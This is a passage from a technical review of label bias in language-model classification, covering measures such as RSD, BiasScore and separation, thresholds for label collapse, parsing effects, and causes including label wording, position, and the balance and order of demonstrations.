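Most earlier studies had judged label bias indirectly, by how much performance improved after a correction. Reif and Schwartz measured it directly on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The tasks include sentiment analysis, topic classification and toxic language detection. For each task, they ran up to 1,000 test texts through ten models from 2023: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The prompts had 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations, and the results are averages over three sets of demonstrations for each number. For Falcon 40B, which needed a lot of compute, they used only 0, 8 and 16 demonstrations and two sets.

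The researchers tested only one instruction wording per task, so their results cannot show how much the bias depends on wording. They also dropped demonstrations that did not fit into 1,024 tokens, so K = 16 can mean fewer than 16 demonstrations on tasks with long texts.

Their first measure, RSD, is the relative standard deviation of class accuracy. The accuracy of a class is its recall, R_i, and acc is the accuracy over all texts:

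$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(R_i - acc)^2}$$

Suppose a model always gives the same label on C classes of equal size. Its accuracy is 1/C. One class has a recall of 1 and the other C − 1 have a recall of 0, so

$$\text{RSD} = C\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^2 + (C-1)\frac{1}{C^2}\right]} = C\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{C^2}} = \sqrt{C-1}$$

A collapsed model therefore has an RSD of 1 with two classes, 1.41 with three and 1.73 with four. Random guessing has an RSD near zero, so RSD, unlike unweighted accuracy (UA), distinguishes it from collapse. However, an RSD of 1 means complete collapse on a two-class task but less severe bias on a four-class task, so averages over tasks with different numbers of classes are hard to interpret.

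A high RSD shows that recall is unequal, but a favoured label is only one possible cause. A model that labels class A correctly and swaps B and C has an RSD of 1.41, the same as a collapsed model with three classes, even though it predicts each label equally often. Comparing the label counts too would distinguish the two cases.

On unbalanced data, RSD also depends on which label the model favours. Always answering A on the 900/100 test set gives an RSD of 0.71, and always answering B gives 6.40, because the formula divides by overall accuracy, which is 0.90 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) replaces overall accuracy with the mean of the class accuracies, which gives both models an RSD of 1.

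Dividing by accuracy makes RSD a relative measure, so recalls of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same value, 0.33, as recalls of 0.2 and 0.1. Lin (2026), in *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification*, shows how a relative measure can hide a large gap between classes. When Llama-2 13B sorted news articles into four topics, its recall was 0.19 for technology and 0.85, 0.98 and 0.97 for the other three. The Gini index, a relative measure borrowed from research on income inequality, was only 0.21, compared with 0.75 for a model that always gives the same label. The RSD for these recalls is 0.44, compared with 1.73 for the single-label model. COBias, the average absolute gap between pairs of recalls, was 0.42, much closer to its single-label value of 0.50. But COBias is higher for recalls of 1, 1, 0 and 0 (0.67) than for a model that always gives the same label.

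Reif and Schwartz's other measure, BiasScore, uses the label probabilities instead of the final answers. They set aside 32 labelled texts per task and averaged the model's label probabilities over the texts of each true class. They then averaged these class means, so that a surplus of one class among the 32 texts would not count as bias. BiasScore is the distance between the resulting mean probabilities, p̄(y), and an even split:

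$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|\bar{p}(y) - \frac{1}{C}\right|$$

This measure of bias ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of labels, so with two labels it cannot exceed 0.5. It adapts a measure by Fei and colleagues, who compared a model's average probabilities on two sets of artificial inputs. They also used one of those sets to correct the model, so that earlier measure could not show how much bias remained after the correction.

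RSD and BiasScore can disagree completely. Here are four imaginary models on a balanced yes/no test set:

| Probability of "yes" | Texts labelled "yes" | Accuracy | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 for every text | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 for every text | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 if the truth is "yes", 0.42 if it is "no" | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 or 0.45, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

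The model in the top row always gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. Its mean probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so its BiasScore is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. But 0.55 is always the higher of the two, so the model labels every text "yes" and has an RSD of 1. The model in the third row has a higher BiasScore but makes no mistakes. Reif and Schwartz call this kind of bias hidden, since it could still cause errors on harder texts, and they recommend reporting both measures.

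RSD follows performance more closely than BiasScore does. For each task, Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight demonstrations with the base version of Llama-2 7B. The correlation with performance was −0.74 for RSD and −0.30 for BiasScore. Choosing the set with the lowest RSD for each task gave an average F1 of 0.553, close to the 0.565 from choosing the best-performing set. Choosing by the lowest BiasScore gave 0.457, slightly worse than the average set (0.470). In the chat version, the two methods did almost equally well, with an F1 of 0.619 for RSD and 0.614 for BiasScore, against an average of 0.571.

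Part of the −0.74 correlation probably comes from how RSD is calculated. RSD divides by accuracy, so it rises when accuracy falls, even if the gap between the classes stays the same. Reif and Schwartz conclude that poor classification is often due to prompts that make the bias worse. The correlation is compatible with that explanation but does not establish it.

### Thresholds for collapse

Guo and Yuan studied the extreme case and set numerical limits for it. Two of their five models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, write from left to right. The other three, LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base, are diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps. The models classified sentences from film reviews and statements from a safety dataset.

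The researchers mainly varied the label words, using 20 pairs that included "positive" and "negative", "safe" and "unsafe", and "cat" and "dog". For ten of the pairs, they kept the same film-review demonstrations and replaced only the labels, for example with "fast" for positive reviews and "slow" for negative ones, so any difference between these pairs must come from the words. The prompts contained up to 30 demonstrations in one of four orders: alternating between the classes, grouped by class, in blocks of up to three, or shuffled. Each combination of model, label pair, order and number of demonstrations (K) was one condition, with 200 texts split evenly between the classes.

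They graded each condition by its accuracy and by the share of texts that received the first label of the pair:

| Grade | Share given the first label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard collapse | At most 5% or at least 95%, in every condition tested for that model and label pair | At most 55% |
| Collapse | At most 20% or at least 80% | At most 60% |
| Drift | At most 35% or at least 65% | At least 70% |
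| Healthy | Between 35% and 65% | At least 85% |

The accuracy limits separate models that ignore the text from models that lean toward one label but still use the text. On a balanced set, a model that gives one label to 80% of the texts must misclassify at least 30% of the texts, so its accuracy cannot exceed 70%. A model that reaches 70% makes as few errors as its skew allows, and Guo and Yuan would not call that collapse. Some results fit no grade, including random guessing that gives each label to half the texts and is 50% accurate. The limits are a matter of judgement, but moving any one of them by five percentage points changed the grade of at most 7% of conditions. In a follow-up with four news topics, collapse meant that at least 70% of the answers were the same label.

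### Separation

Guo and Yuan also looked for a sign of collapse in the label probabilities. For a text x and the label words w₊ and w₋, they define separation as the log-odds of the two words at the point where the answer begins:

$$\text{sep}(x) = \log\frac{P(w_+ \mid x)}{P(w_- \mid x)}$$

This is the quantity e(x) + b from the simple model of label bias above. Measuring it takes one run of the model per text and no true labels. A value of zero means the two words are equally likely, and a value of 3 means the first is about 20 times as likely as the second.

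A good classifier produces large separations, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a large value for a single text is not evidence of bias. Over a balanced set of texts these values roughly cancel, so a large average indicates a bias toward one label. Guo and Yuan tested whether an average above 3 in absolute value identifies conditions in which at least 80% of the written answers were the same label. Over 1,502 conditions, precision was 92.5% and recall was 84.7%. With cut-offs from 2 to 5 and stricter or looser definitions of collapse, precision ranged from 77% to 99% and recall from 52% to 95%.

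The test's precision would be lower where collapse is less common. The paper reports 64 false positives, which implies that about 930 of the 1,502 conditions had collapsed and that the test wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. If only one prompt in ten collapsed and these error rates stayed the same, fewer than half of the flagged prompts would have collapsed.

Separation also fails to detect collapse in some models. With "true" and "false" as labels, LLaDA-Instruct wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the texts in alternating prompts, although its label probabilities classified 65% to 94% of them correctly. Its mean separation ranged from −1.9 to just above zero, so the test missed the collapse. LLaDA-Instruct reaches its answer over several steps, but separation measures only one of them. The two left-to-right models showed no comparable lasting pattern.

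A fixed cut-off has a more general weakness. The model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 has a separation of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, far below 3, but it has collapsed completely. What matters is how large the average is compared with the variation from text to text. The criterion in signal detection theory takes this variation into account. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

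$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

The film-review classifier in the confusion matrix above had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60, which give a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. The negative c means that the classifier answers "Positive" too readily. If the theory's assumptions hold, a model with the same d′ and a c of zero would be about 70% accurate on this set, instead of 65%.

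These formulas stop working when collapse is complete, because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. Laubrock changed the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% and measured the effect on both quantities. In 48 of 72 comparisons, c moved toward "AI", and in the other 24 it did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer with either prompt. The written answers of such a model cannot show whether it has any usable evidence, but its label probabilities might.

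Anyone with a balanced, labelled test set can detect collapse from a model's written answers, because Guo and Yuan's definition of collapse needs only the label shares and the accuracy. They argue that detection requires a measurement inside the model, since the accuracy of a collapsed model looks like that of a guessing one, but this overstates the case. Separation is more useful as a quick check before a model has written any answers, and it is unavailable when a company's interface does not return label probabilities.

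### How parsing can create or hide a collapse

Any measure that uses written answers depends on the parser, the program that turns those answers into labels. The first-token check that missed 200 "ancient" answers also misread "toxic", which one tokenizer splits into "to" and "xic". Capital letters caused a worse error when Llama-3 answered "TRUE" and "FALSE" but the parser expected lower case. In one condition, the parser counted only 25% of the answers as "true", which wrongly suggested a lean toward "false". After Guo and Yuan corrected the parser, the share was 85%.

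The prompt needs equal care. An earlier version of Guo and Yuan's prompt had a space after the final "Answer:". Removing the space changed both how the models split the label into tokens and the direction of the bias.

Answers outside the label set can look like collapse. With "right" and "left" as labels and eight alternating demonstrations, iLLaDA answered "right" for only 20% of the texts, which is at the threshold for collapse. But between 37% and 80% of its answers, depending on K, were neither label, and at least 90% of the rest were correct. Guo and Yuan therefore excluded conditions with more than 30% unusable answers from their collapse counts. Answers outside the label set can also hide collapse. In their four-topic test, two versions of the diffusion model Dream never wrote any of the labels when the prompt had 12 or more demonstrations. Judged by written answers, they had no collapsed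 conditions, but their label probabilities mostly favoured a single label.

Scoring the labels avoids unusable answers but hides how likely the labels were. If "yes" has a probability of 0.0011 and "no" has 0.0009, rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.55 and 0.45, the same as for a model that assigned all its probability to those two words. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) defends rescaling for comparisons between models, because two models with identical preferences among the options would otherwise seem different if one put 10% of its probability on other words and the other put 90% there. This is also a good reason to rescale when measuring label bias, but the total probability of the labels before rescaling is worth reporting too.

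Some parsers assign a label when they cannot find one in the expected place. The simplest version records every unreadable answer as "No". Suppose a model classifies a balanced set perfectly, but 30% of its answers in each class are unreadable. The parsed results would then be 65% "No", which is enough to count as drift in Guo and Yuan's scheme, although the model has no bias.

Other fallback rules are less obvious. If the label field is missing, *ScopeBench* (2026) searches the whole response for a keyword, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the last label word in the text, so "positive rather than negative" would count as negative. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an option, so a reply beginning "A typical respondent would choose C" would count as A. A model that often writes such sentences would seem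 to favour option A. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) avoids the problem by accepting only answers in the exact format required and recording everything else as a failure.

Studies differ in how they score failures to give a valid label. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of questions from a US law exam, counts them as wrong answers. *LeanReviewBench* leaves them out of precision, recall and F1 but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy, so accuracy is computed on a different set of texts from the other three scores. The choice can determine whether a bias is visible. Suppose a model labels 100 harmless comments correctly, labels 20 of 100 hateful comments correctly and refuses to answer for the other 80. Recall is 100% for both classes and RSD is zero if the refusals are excluded, but recall for the hateful class falls to 20% and RSD rises to 0.67 if they count as errors. *When Synthetic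 Users Fail* reports its results both ways, because failures may be more common for some kinds of text than for others. Another option for measuring label bias is to add a "no valid label" column to the confusion matrix.

Parsing failure rates vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser failed on 98.7% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers to a set of easy science questions and on none of the 9B version's answers. In *ScopeBench*, 17 of 21 models gave no unreadable answers.

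The rate of unusable answers also changes with the number of demonstrations, but not always in the same direction. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, examined 5,400 classifications of election misinformation and found 38 times as many failures with few-shot prompts as with zero-shot prompts. Simple parsing problems accounted for 70.8% of the failures. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* found the reverse for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which gave far fewer unreadable answers once the prompt included an example. In 47 of Guo and Yuan's 50 zero-shot conditions, at least 98% of the answers were unusable because the models wrote neither label. An apparent change in label bias between zero-shot and few-shot prompts may therefore partly reflect a change in how many answers the parser could read.

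## Why does a model favour one label before it has seen any example?

Label probabilities can be lopsided even with a zero-shot prompt. Since the prompt contains no examples, the constant b in e(x) + b must come from the label words, the rest of the prompt or the way the user reads the answer. The evidence term e(x) can also favour one label on average, if the texts share vocabulary that the model associates with that label.

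Fei and colleagues distinguish three types of label bias. Vanilla-label bias is a tendency to predict certain label names whatever the context. Domain-label bias comes from the kind of text in the dataset. Context-label bias comes from the prompt around the text, including any demonstrations.

### Common words as labels

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tends to answer with words that are common in its training text, which they call common token bias. When completing factual statements, it often gave a common answer such as "America" where the correct one was rare. The bias also appeared when GPT-3 classified entries from DBPedia, an encyclopedia dataset with 14 equally large classes. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With no demonstrations, the correlation between how often a label name appears on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67 across the 14 names.

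A correlation of 0.67 means that frequency accounts for about 45% of the variation in prediction rates. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 labels, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9. "Book" may also differ from "artist" in ways other than frequency, such as how naturally it fits the end of the prompt.

Training gives a reason to expect a frequency effect. Without context, the best prediction for the next word is to give every word a probability equal to its overall frequency. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes how models early in training do almost exactly this, whatever text comes before. Some of this effect remains in the finished model. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) examined two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, and found that a bias parameter makes frequent words more likely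 and rare words less likely. The parameter sits in the last block of the network, where internal states are turned into word probabilities. It is the same for every input, so it acts much like the constant b.

### Changing only the label words

Guo and Yuan's label swaps provide a more direct test. The table gives the share of texts that received the first label of a pair, with eight alternating demonstrations and a test set split evenly between the classes:

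| Label words | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| large / small | 100% | 62% | 51% | 97% | 48% |
| kind / cruel | 100% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows come from the ten pairs that share the same film-review demonstrations, so only the words can explain the differences between them. "Strong" and "weak" were the only pair of the 20 that worked in all five models. "Circle" and "square" were not among the ten controlled pairs, but "circle" received more than 80% of the answers in 170 of the 172 conditions with at least four demonstrations. The result also depends on the model, since "kind" and "cruel" worked in iLLaDA while the other four models collapsed.

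The models hardly ever wrote either label without demonstrations, so Guo and Yuan measured the models' initial preferences using label probabilities after two shorter prompts. The first contained only the text to classify and "Answer:", and the second only "Answer:". With the first prompt, all five models favoured "circle", giving it an average probability of 0.70 to 0.83.

The researchers then checked how often each preference pointed to the label that won when the model collapsed with demonstrations. They did the same for plain word frequency, using only cases in which one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other:

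| Predictor of the winning label | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preference with the text and "Answer:" | 33 of 45 | 73% |
| Preference with "Answer:" alone | 28 of 37 | 76% |
| The more frequent word | 7 of 14 | 50% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. When the model's preference was clear, with log-odds above 1 or below -1, the first two figures rose to 83% and 86%. Guo and Yuan conclude that the preference is internal to the model and is not an effect of word frequency.

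The frequency test is too small to support such a firm conclusion. A result of 7 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 77%, and results for the same words in different models are not fully independent. However, a follow-up with three new word pairs strengthens the case against a simple frequency rule. In seven of the nine collapsed combinations of model and pair, the model preferred the rarer word when given "Answer:" alone.

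The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A word count covers every context in which a word occurs, but a classifier's output depends on how likely the word is after a cue such as "Answer:". For example, "and" is far more common than "yes" but much less likely to be an answer. Overall frequency could therefore be a fair guide to a model's bias among 14 encyclopedia topics but a poor one for pairs such as "wet" and "dry".

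A model's initial preference does not determine whether it collapses or which label it collapses to. Llama-3 favoured "wet" with no demonstrations but collapsed to "dry" with them. iLLaDA slightly favoured "safe" at first, then answered "unsafe" for every text in all 51 conditions with four or more demonstrations. With the labels "positive" and "negative", LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA initially favoured "positive" to a similar degree (0.77 and 0.70), but only LLaDA-Base collapsed.

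### Four labels instead of two

The initial preference predicts which label a model will collapse onto less well when there are more labels. Guo and Yuan's follow-up with four news topics used 12 sets of label words. In 435 collapsed conditions, the model collapsed onto its zero-shot favourite 144 times, or 33%, compared with 25% by chance. Knowing the preference closed about a ninth of the gap between chance and perfect prediction, compared with almost half when there were two labels.

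The choice of words still made a large difference. With "north", "south", "east" and "west", the three LLaDA-family models collapsed to "west" in all 45 conditions with at least 12 demonstrations. With "war", "victory", "profit" and "discovery", which relate loosely to the four topics, the same models collapsed in 12 of 45.

"West" was also the zero-shot favourite of five of the seven models. Guo and Yuan take such agreement as a sign that word frequency contributes to the preference, but this explanation fits poorly with their own result for two labels. Models trained on similar text could share a preference for other reasons, such as the phrases in which the word usually appears.

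### Where the preference appears in the network

Guo and Yuan used the logit lens to find the layer where the preference arises. This technique applies the model's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer, which gives the word probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the two label words stayed about equally likely through the middle layers. Their probabilities separated only near the end, and the gap peaked between layers 29 and 32 out of 32.

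In LLaDA-Base, by contrast, four pairs, including "circle"/"square" and "true"/"false", already had a large gap at layer 0, where the network has only converted tokens into vectors. For these pairs, the preference may be part of how the model represents the words themselves.

The prompts for this test had eight demonstrations, so the results do not isolate the zero-shot preference. A reading near zero in the middle layers is also only weak evidence that the preference is absent there, because those layers can hold information in a form that the final output step cannot decode. Guo and Yuan do not determine what in the training data makes a pair of words collapse.

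### The vocabulary of the texts

A model can have no general preference between two label words but strongly favour one on a particular dataset. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on a task with hateful and neutral tweets, replacing the tweet with random words. It favoured neither label when the words were random English words. When they were drawn from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, although the words came from both classes and formed no sentences.

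They define domain-label bias as the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|p(y \mid x_{\text{Eng}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{i.d.}})\right|$$

Here x_Eng is a string of random English words and x_i.d. is a string of random in-domain words, taken from the dataset. Both strings are as long as the dataset's average text. If random English words give 0.5 for each label, the bias for the tweets is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. The largest possible bias from that even split is 0.5.

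Fei and colleagues explain the mechanism using the example of a model that reads medical descriptions and labels each patient "sick" or "healthy". Most medical descriptions in the training text concern people with health problems. The model therefore associates words common in such descriptions with "sick", and these words push its answer that way even when the patient is well. In the simple formula, the average of e(x) over the dataset is no longer zero. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9, so a harmless tweet would need that much evidence in the other direction to reach an even split.

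This association may be right for ordinary text but wrong for the test set. Online posts full of insults may well be hateful more often than not, but the people who build a dataset often choose roughly equal numbers from each class. To make the test harder, they may also include harmless posts that look hateful, and Fei and colleagues suggest that such examples add to the bias.

The size of the bias depends on the task. Across 24 datasets, it was largest for detection tasks, such as finding hate speech, and smallest for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Among sentiment tasks, it was small for film reviews but much larger for financial statements and poems, which are rarer kinds of text. The datasets with the most bias were largely the same across five models, GPT-J and four sizes of GPT-3.

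GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing on the datasets with the most domain-label bias, even with eight demonstrations. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the failures, because detecting irony or hate may be harder than sorting news. In a more informative test, Fei and colleagues replaced the label names "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", and then with "X" and "Y". With these names, estimating the model's bias from random English words gave nearly the same result as estimating it from words in the tweets. So domain-label bias depends on a link between the vocabulary of the texts and the meaning of the label.

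The same link also helps the model classify the text. Before correction, GPT-J did better with the less relevant label names. After a correction for domain-label bias, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results of the three pairs. Replacing a meaningful label with an arbitrary one therefore removes a source of bias but also some of the model's ability to do the task.

### Synonyms that compete with a label

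Another cause is how the user reads the answer. When a user scores the labels, only the exact label words count, but a language model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. The option "puddle" can then score higher, even if the model gives more probability to baths in total. The paper calls this effect surface form competition.

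In classification, the effect favours labels that have few common synonyms. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 chose correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but it picked "Canada" when they changed "USA" to "U.S. of A.".

The researchers tested the explanation on COPA, a dataset in which a model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Ordinary scoring compares the probabilities of these two endings. The researchers reversed the item so that the model scored the same ending, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the ending is the same in both cases, neither option can lose probability to its own synonyms.

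In the example's original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the ending's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making the ending roughly 55 times less likely although the meaning barely changes. In the reversed order, the log-probability was about −12 for both versions.

The overall results give only modest support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that surface form competition was the main reason why raw probabilities did worse than their corrected scores. Reversing the order, which removes the competition, raised the average accuracy of raw probabilities across the eight models they tested from 71.9% to 72.7%. Their correction, which divides each option's probability by its probability without the question, reached 74.8% in the original order. Removing the competition therefore brought only about a quarter of the gain from the correction, and three of the eight models became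 less accurate. The comparison doesn't rule out their explanation, because reversing a sentence changes more than the competition between synonyms.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition cannot matter. Let PMA be the total probability of the listed options, ŷ the most likely option and y₂ the second. Synonyms cannot change the prediction if

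$$1 - \text{PMA} < p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is all the probability outside the options. When the inequality holds, the second option would still be less probable than the first even if all of that probability belonged to synonyms of the second. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left over, which is less than the gap of 0.20. The earlier example of "Positive" at 0.40 and "Negative" at 0.10 fails this test, because the remaining 0.50 exceeds the gap of 0.30.

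Listing the options in the prompt removes most of the problem. On a set of exam questions with no demonstrations, it raised the models' average probability mass on the answer choices (PMA) from 0% to 67%, even when the prompt left out the question. With two demonstrations that also listed the options, synonyms could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions.

But accuracy did not always improve. Two of the six models, OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, were most accurate when the options had the lowest total probability. The questions were multiple-choice with new options each time, so the size of the effect may differ for a fixed set of labels. Surface form competition is most plausible as a cause of label bias when the prompt never names the labels.

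Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, describe a related distortion, renormalization bias, which arises when a program allows only the label words as output and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the labels are "joy" and "sadness", and a model gives "joy" a probability of 0.02, "sadness" 0.01, and "grief" and "sorrow" 0.05 together. Rescaling gives "joy" 0.67, whereas counting "grief" and "sorrow" as sadness would give it only 0.25.

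Rescaling divides both probabilities by the same number, so it does not change which label wins. "Joy" wins in this example because the program ignores the synonyms, which it would also do without rescaling. Rescaling does add overconfidence, and Badhe and colleagues mainly measured this effect. They tested two small models, Qwen-3 1.7B and Phi-4-mini, on classifying emotions in Reddit comments and on detecting toxic comments.

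Summing the probabilities of words with similar meanings cut Qwen's average gap between confidence and accuracy on the emotion data from 0.574 to 0.069. Its macro-F1 rose much less, from 0.229 to 0.267. The higher F1 means some predictions changed, but none of the paper's measures shows whether the errors had favoured particular labels.

### Labels of different lengths

A label's score also depends on how many tokens it contains. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows this effect with Llama 3.1 8B, which had to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics. With raw probabilities and no demonstrations, the model greatly overused short labels such as "Health" and "Sports". After length normalisation, it overused "Business & Finance" instead.

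The second result arises because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Suppose the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.10. For "Business & Finance", it gives "Business" 0.04, then "&" 0.50, then "Finance" 0.98. The raw probability of the longer label is the product of the three, 0.0196, so "Sports" scores higher. Length normalisation takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 0.0196, or 0.27, so "Business & Finance" scores higher. But the last two tokens are likely mostly because they complete a familiar phrase, so they provide little evidence about the question.

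A model can favour one label even when both are the same length. In each of Guo and Yuan's three new label pairs, the two labels had the same number of tokens in all five models. With "new" and "old", which are one token each, four of the five models still collapsed toward "old".

### Labels with no meaning of their own

Reif and Schwartz used 18 of their 279 tasks to test whether word meaning fully explains label bias. In these tasks, labels such as A, B, C and D only identify an option, as in multiple-choice questions or a choice between two endings to a story. If word meaning were the whole cause, a model should show no bias between these labels.

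In most settings, the models were less biased on these 18 tasks than on the full set, especially with few or no demonstrations. But RSD remained fairly high throughout. Instruction-tuned models with eight or more demonstrations were often more biased on the interchangeable labels than on the full set.

Word meaning therefore contributes to label bias, but it cannot be the only cause. The 18 tasks also differ from the others in content and difficulty, so this comparison isolates the effect of the label words less well than changing them on one dataset would.

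When options are lettered, a model that favours A could be favouring the letter or the first position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tried to separate the two. Shuffling the letters, so that B could mark any position, changed the bias little. Removing the letters usually reduced it a lot, and the paper concludes that a preference for certain letters is a primary cause. The exceptions were two Llama-2 models, whose bias rose slightly on two of three datasets without the letters, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

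*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and found that its effect varied too much between models to settle the question. Replacing A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order did not remove the bias, and shuffling those symbols changed it unpredictably. Since the symbols were all rare, this is further evidence that frequency does not fully explain the bias.

Studies also disagree about which option models favour. In *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024), most models leaned toward B or C. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer in each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D, but this design cannot show whether they avoided the letter or the position. In *MORABLES*, GPT-4o showed little or no bias, while Llama 3.3 favoured the second option and DeepSeek V3 chose the last one less often.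 The Llama and DeepSeek patterns persisted when the options had numbers instead of letters, which suggests that position mattered more than the letter for those two models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this literature and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not.

Position also matters for meaningful labels, because many zero-shot prompts list the classes. *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023) tested ChatGPT on TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities, and shuffled the list of 42 labels before every prediction. ChatGPT changed its answer on 87.9% of the texts when the same labels appeared in a different order.

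Some of those changes may only reflect a hard task with many similar classes. But because the order was random, a model that ignored position would choose labels from every part of the list about equally often, and ChatGPT chose labels near the top more often. A user who always lists "positive" before "negative" may therefore think the model prefers the word "positive" when it actually prefers whichever label comes first.

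### Too little evidence

All these preferences matter most when the model gets little evidence from the text, because a small b then decides the answer. Missing knowledge can also create a preference in yes/no questions. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that models tend to answer negatively when they lack the knowledge to answer. The format of the question influenced this tendency more than the meaning of the negative answer did.

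Adding relevant background to the prompt generally reduced the lean toward "No", and so did offering "I don't know" as a third option. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering tended to increase it. A fixed constant b does not describe this lean well, because it depends on what information the model has about each question. The same model could therefore seem unbiased on familiar topics and strongly biased on obscure ones.

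## How do the class balance and order of the examples shift predictions?

The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt convey the task, but they also add another source of label bias, because one label may be more common than the others and one has to come last. Researchers isolate these effects by keeping the number of demonstrations fixed and changing only their classes or their order.

### Four examples in a GPT-3 prompt

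Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and counted how often it answered "Positive" on a balanced test set. When one label was more common among the four examples, the model usually gave that label far too often. They call this majority-label bias.

The model also showed recency bias, a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. After two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones, it strongly favoured "Negative", although the prompt was balanced. Recency bias could also outweigh the preference for the majority label. With three positive demonstrations followed by one negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

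The researchers then drew ten sets of four demonstrations and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to random guessing, to 93.4%. These figures are the extremes, and a typical change of order may matter much less.

Recency bias also appeared when GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples. It repeated the answers from the first two examples about 8 percentage points more often than was correct, and the answers from the third and fourth examples 14 and 16 points more often.

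### Imbalance on a wider range of tasks

Reif and Schwartz tested class imbalance on the 197 two-label tasks in their collection. Each prompt had eight demonstrations in random order, split 4:4, 5:3, 6:2, 7:1 or 8:0 between the labels. For every uneven split, they used one set with more examples of the first label and one with more of the second. They tested Llama-2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions.

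On average, class imbalance up to 6:2 made little difference. Performance and both measures of bias (RSD and BiasScore) became clearly worse only when one class had a single demonstration or none. The instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than the base models.

Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, found that the effect varied widely between models and tasks. They used three datasets:

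- BoolQ has yes/no questions about general knowledge (50 demonstrations per prompt).
- RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another (10 demonstrations).
- COVID-5G has tweets about a conspiracy theory, in three classes (28 demonstrations).

For the two yes/no datasets, they raised the share of one label in the prompt from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then counted the share of these mixes in which weighted F1 stayed within 10% of the model's best result on that dataset. Here are the results for four of their five models, without and with a written instruction in the prompt:

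| Model | BoolQ | RTE | COVID-5G |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 7B | 55% → 64% | 73% → 82% | 40% → 47% |
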